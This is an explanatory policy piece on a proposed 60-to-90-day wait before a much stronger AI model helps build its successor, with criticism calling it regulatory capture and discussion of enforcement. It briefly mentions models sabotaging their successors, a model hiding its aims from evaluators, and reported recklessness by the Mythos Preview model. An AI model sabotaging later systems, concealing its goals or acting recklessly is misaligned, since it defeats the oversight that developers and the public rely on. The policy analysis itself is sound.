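In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule on internal use. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

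The wait would delay a model's work on its successor, the step that makes sabotage through later models possible. If it had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, the model could not have worked on its successor until 25 April, or 25 May with the 90-day wait. Staff could presumably have used it for other work in the meantime, and Anthropic discovered the model's recklessness during ordinary use. But 90 days might not be enough to expose a model that hides its aims, and "much stronger" would need a definition that a company couldn't avoid by improving its models in small steps.

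*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape, for their own benefit, the rules meant to restrain them. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays that might ruin a smaller company, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Still, a wait that applied only to much stronger models would hold back the leading companies most, since they have those models and gain most from using them in research. Lawmakers could protect smaller developers with a revenue limit like the one in the state laws. The objection is stronger against giving officials broad power to block training, which a well-connected company could try to turn against its rivals.

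The 60- or 90-day wait would be hard to enforce because officials would need to know when the stronger model first became usable and whether anyone had used it to develop its successor. A quarterly summary could arrive after the wait had ended, so the rule would depend on having evaluators inside the company from the start.
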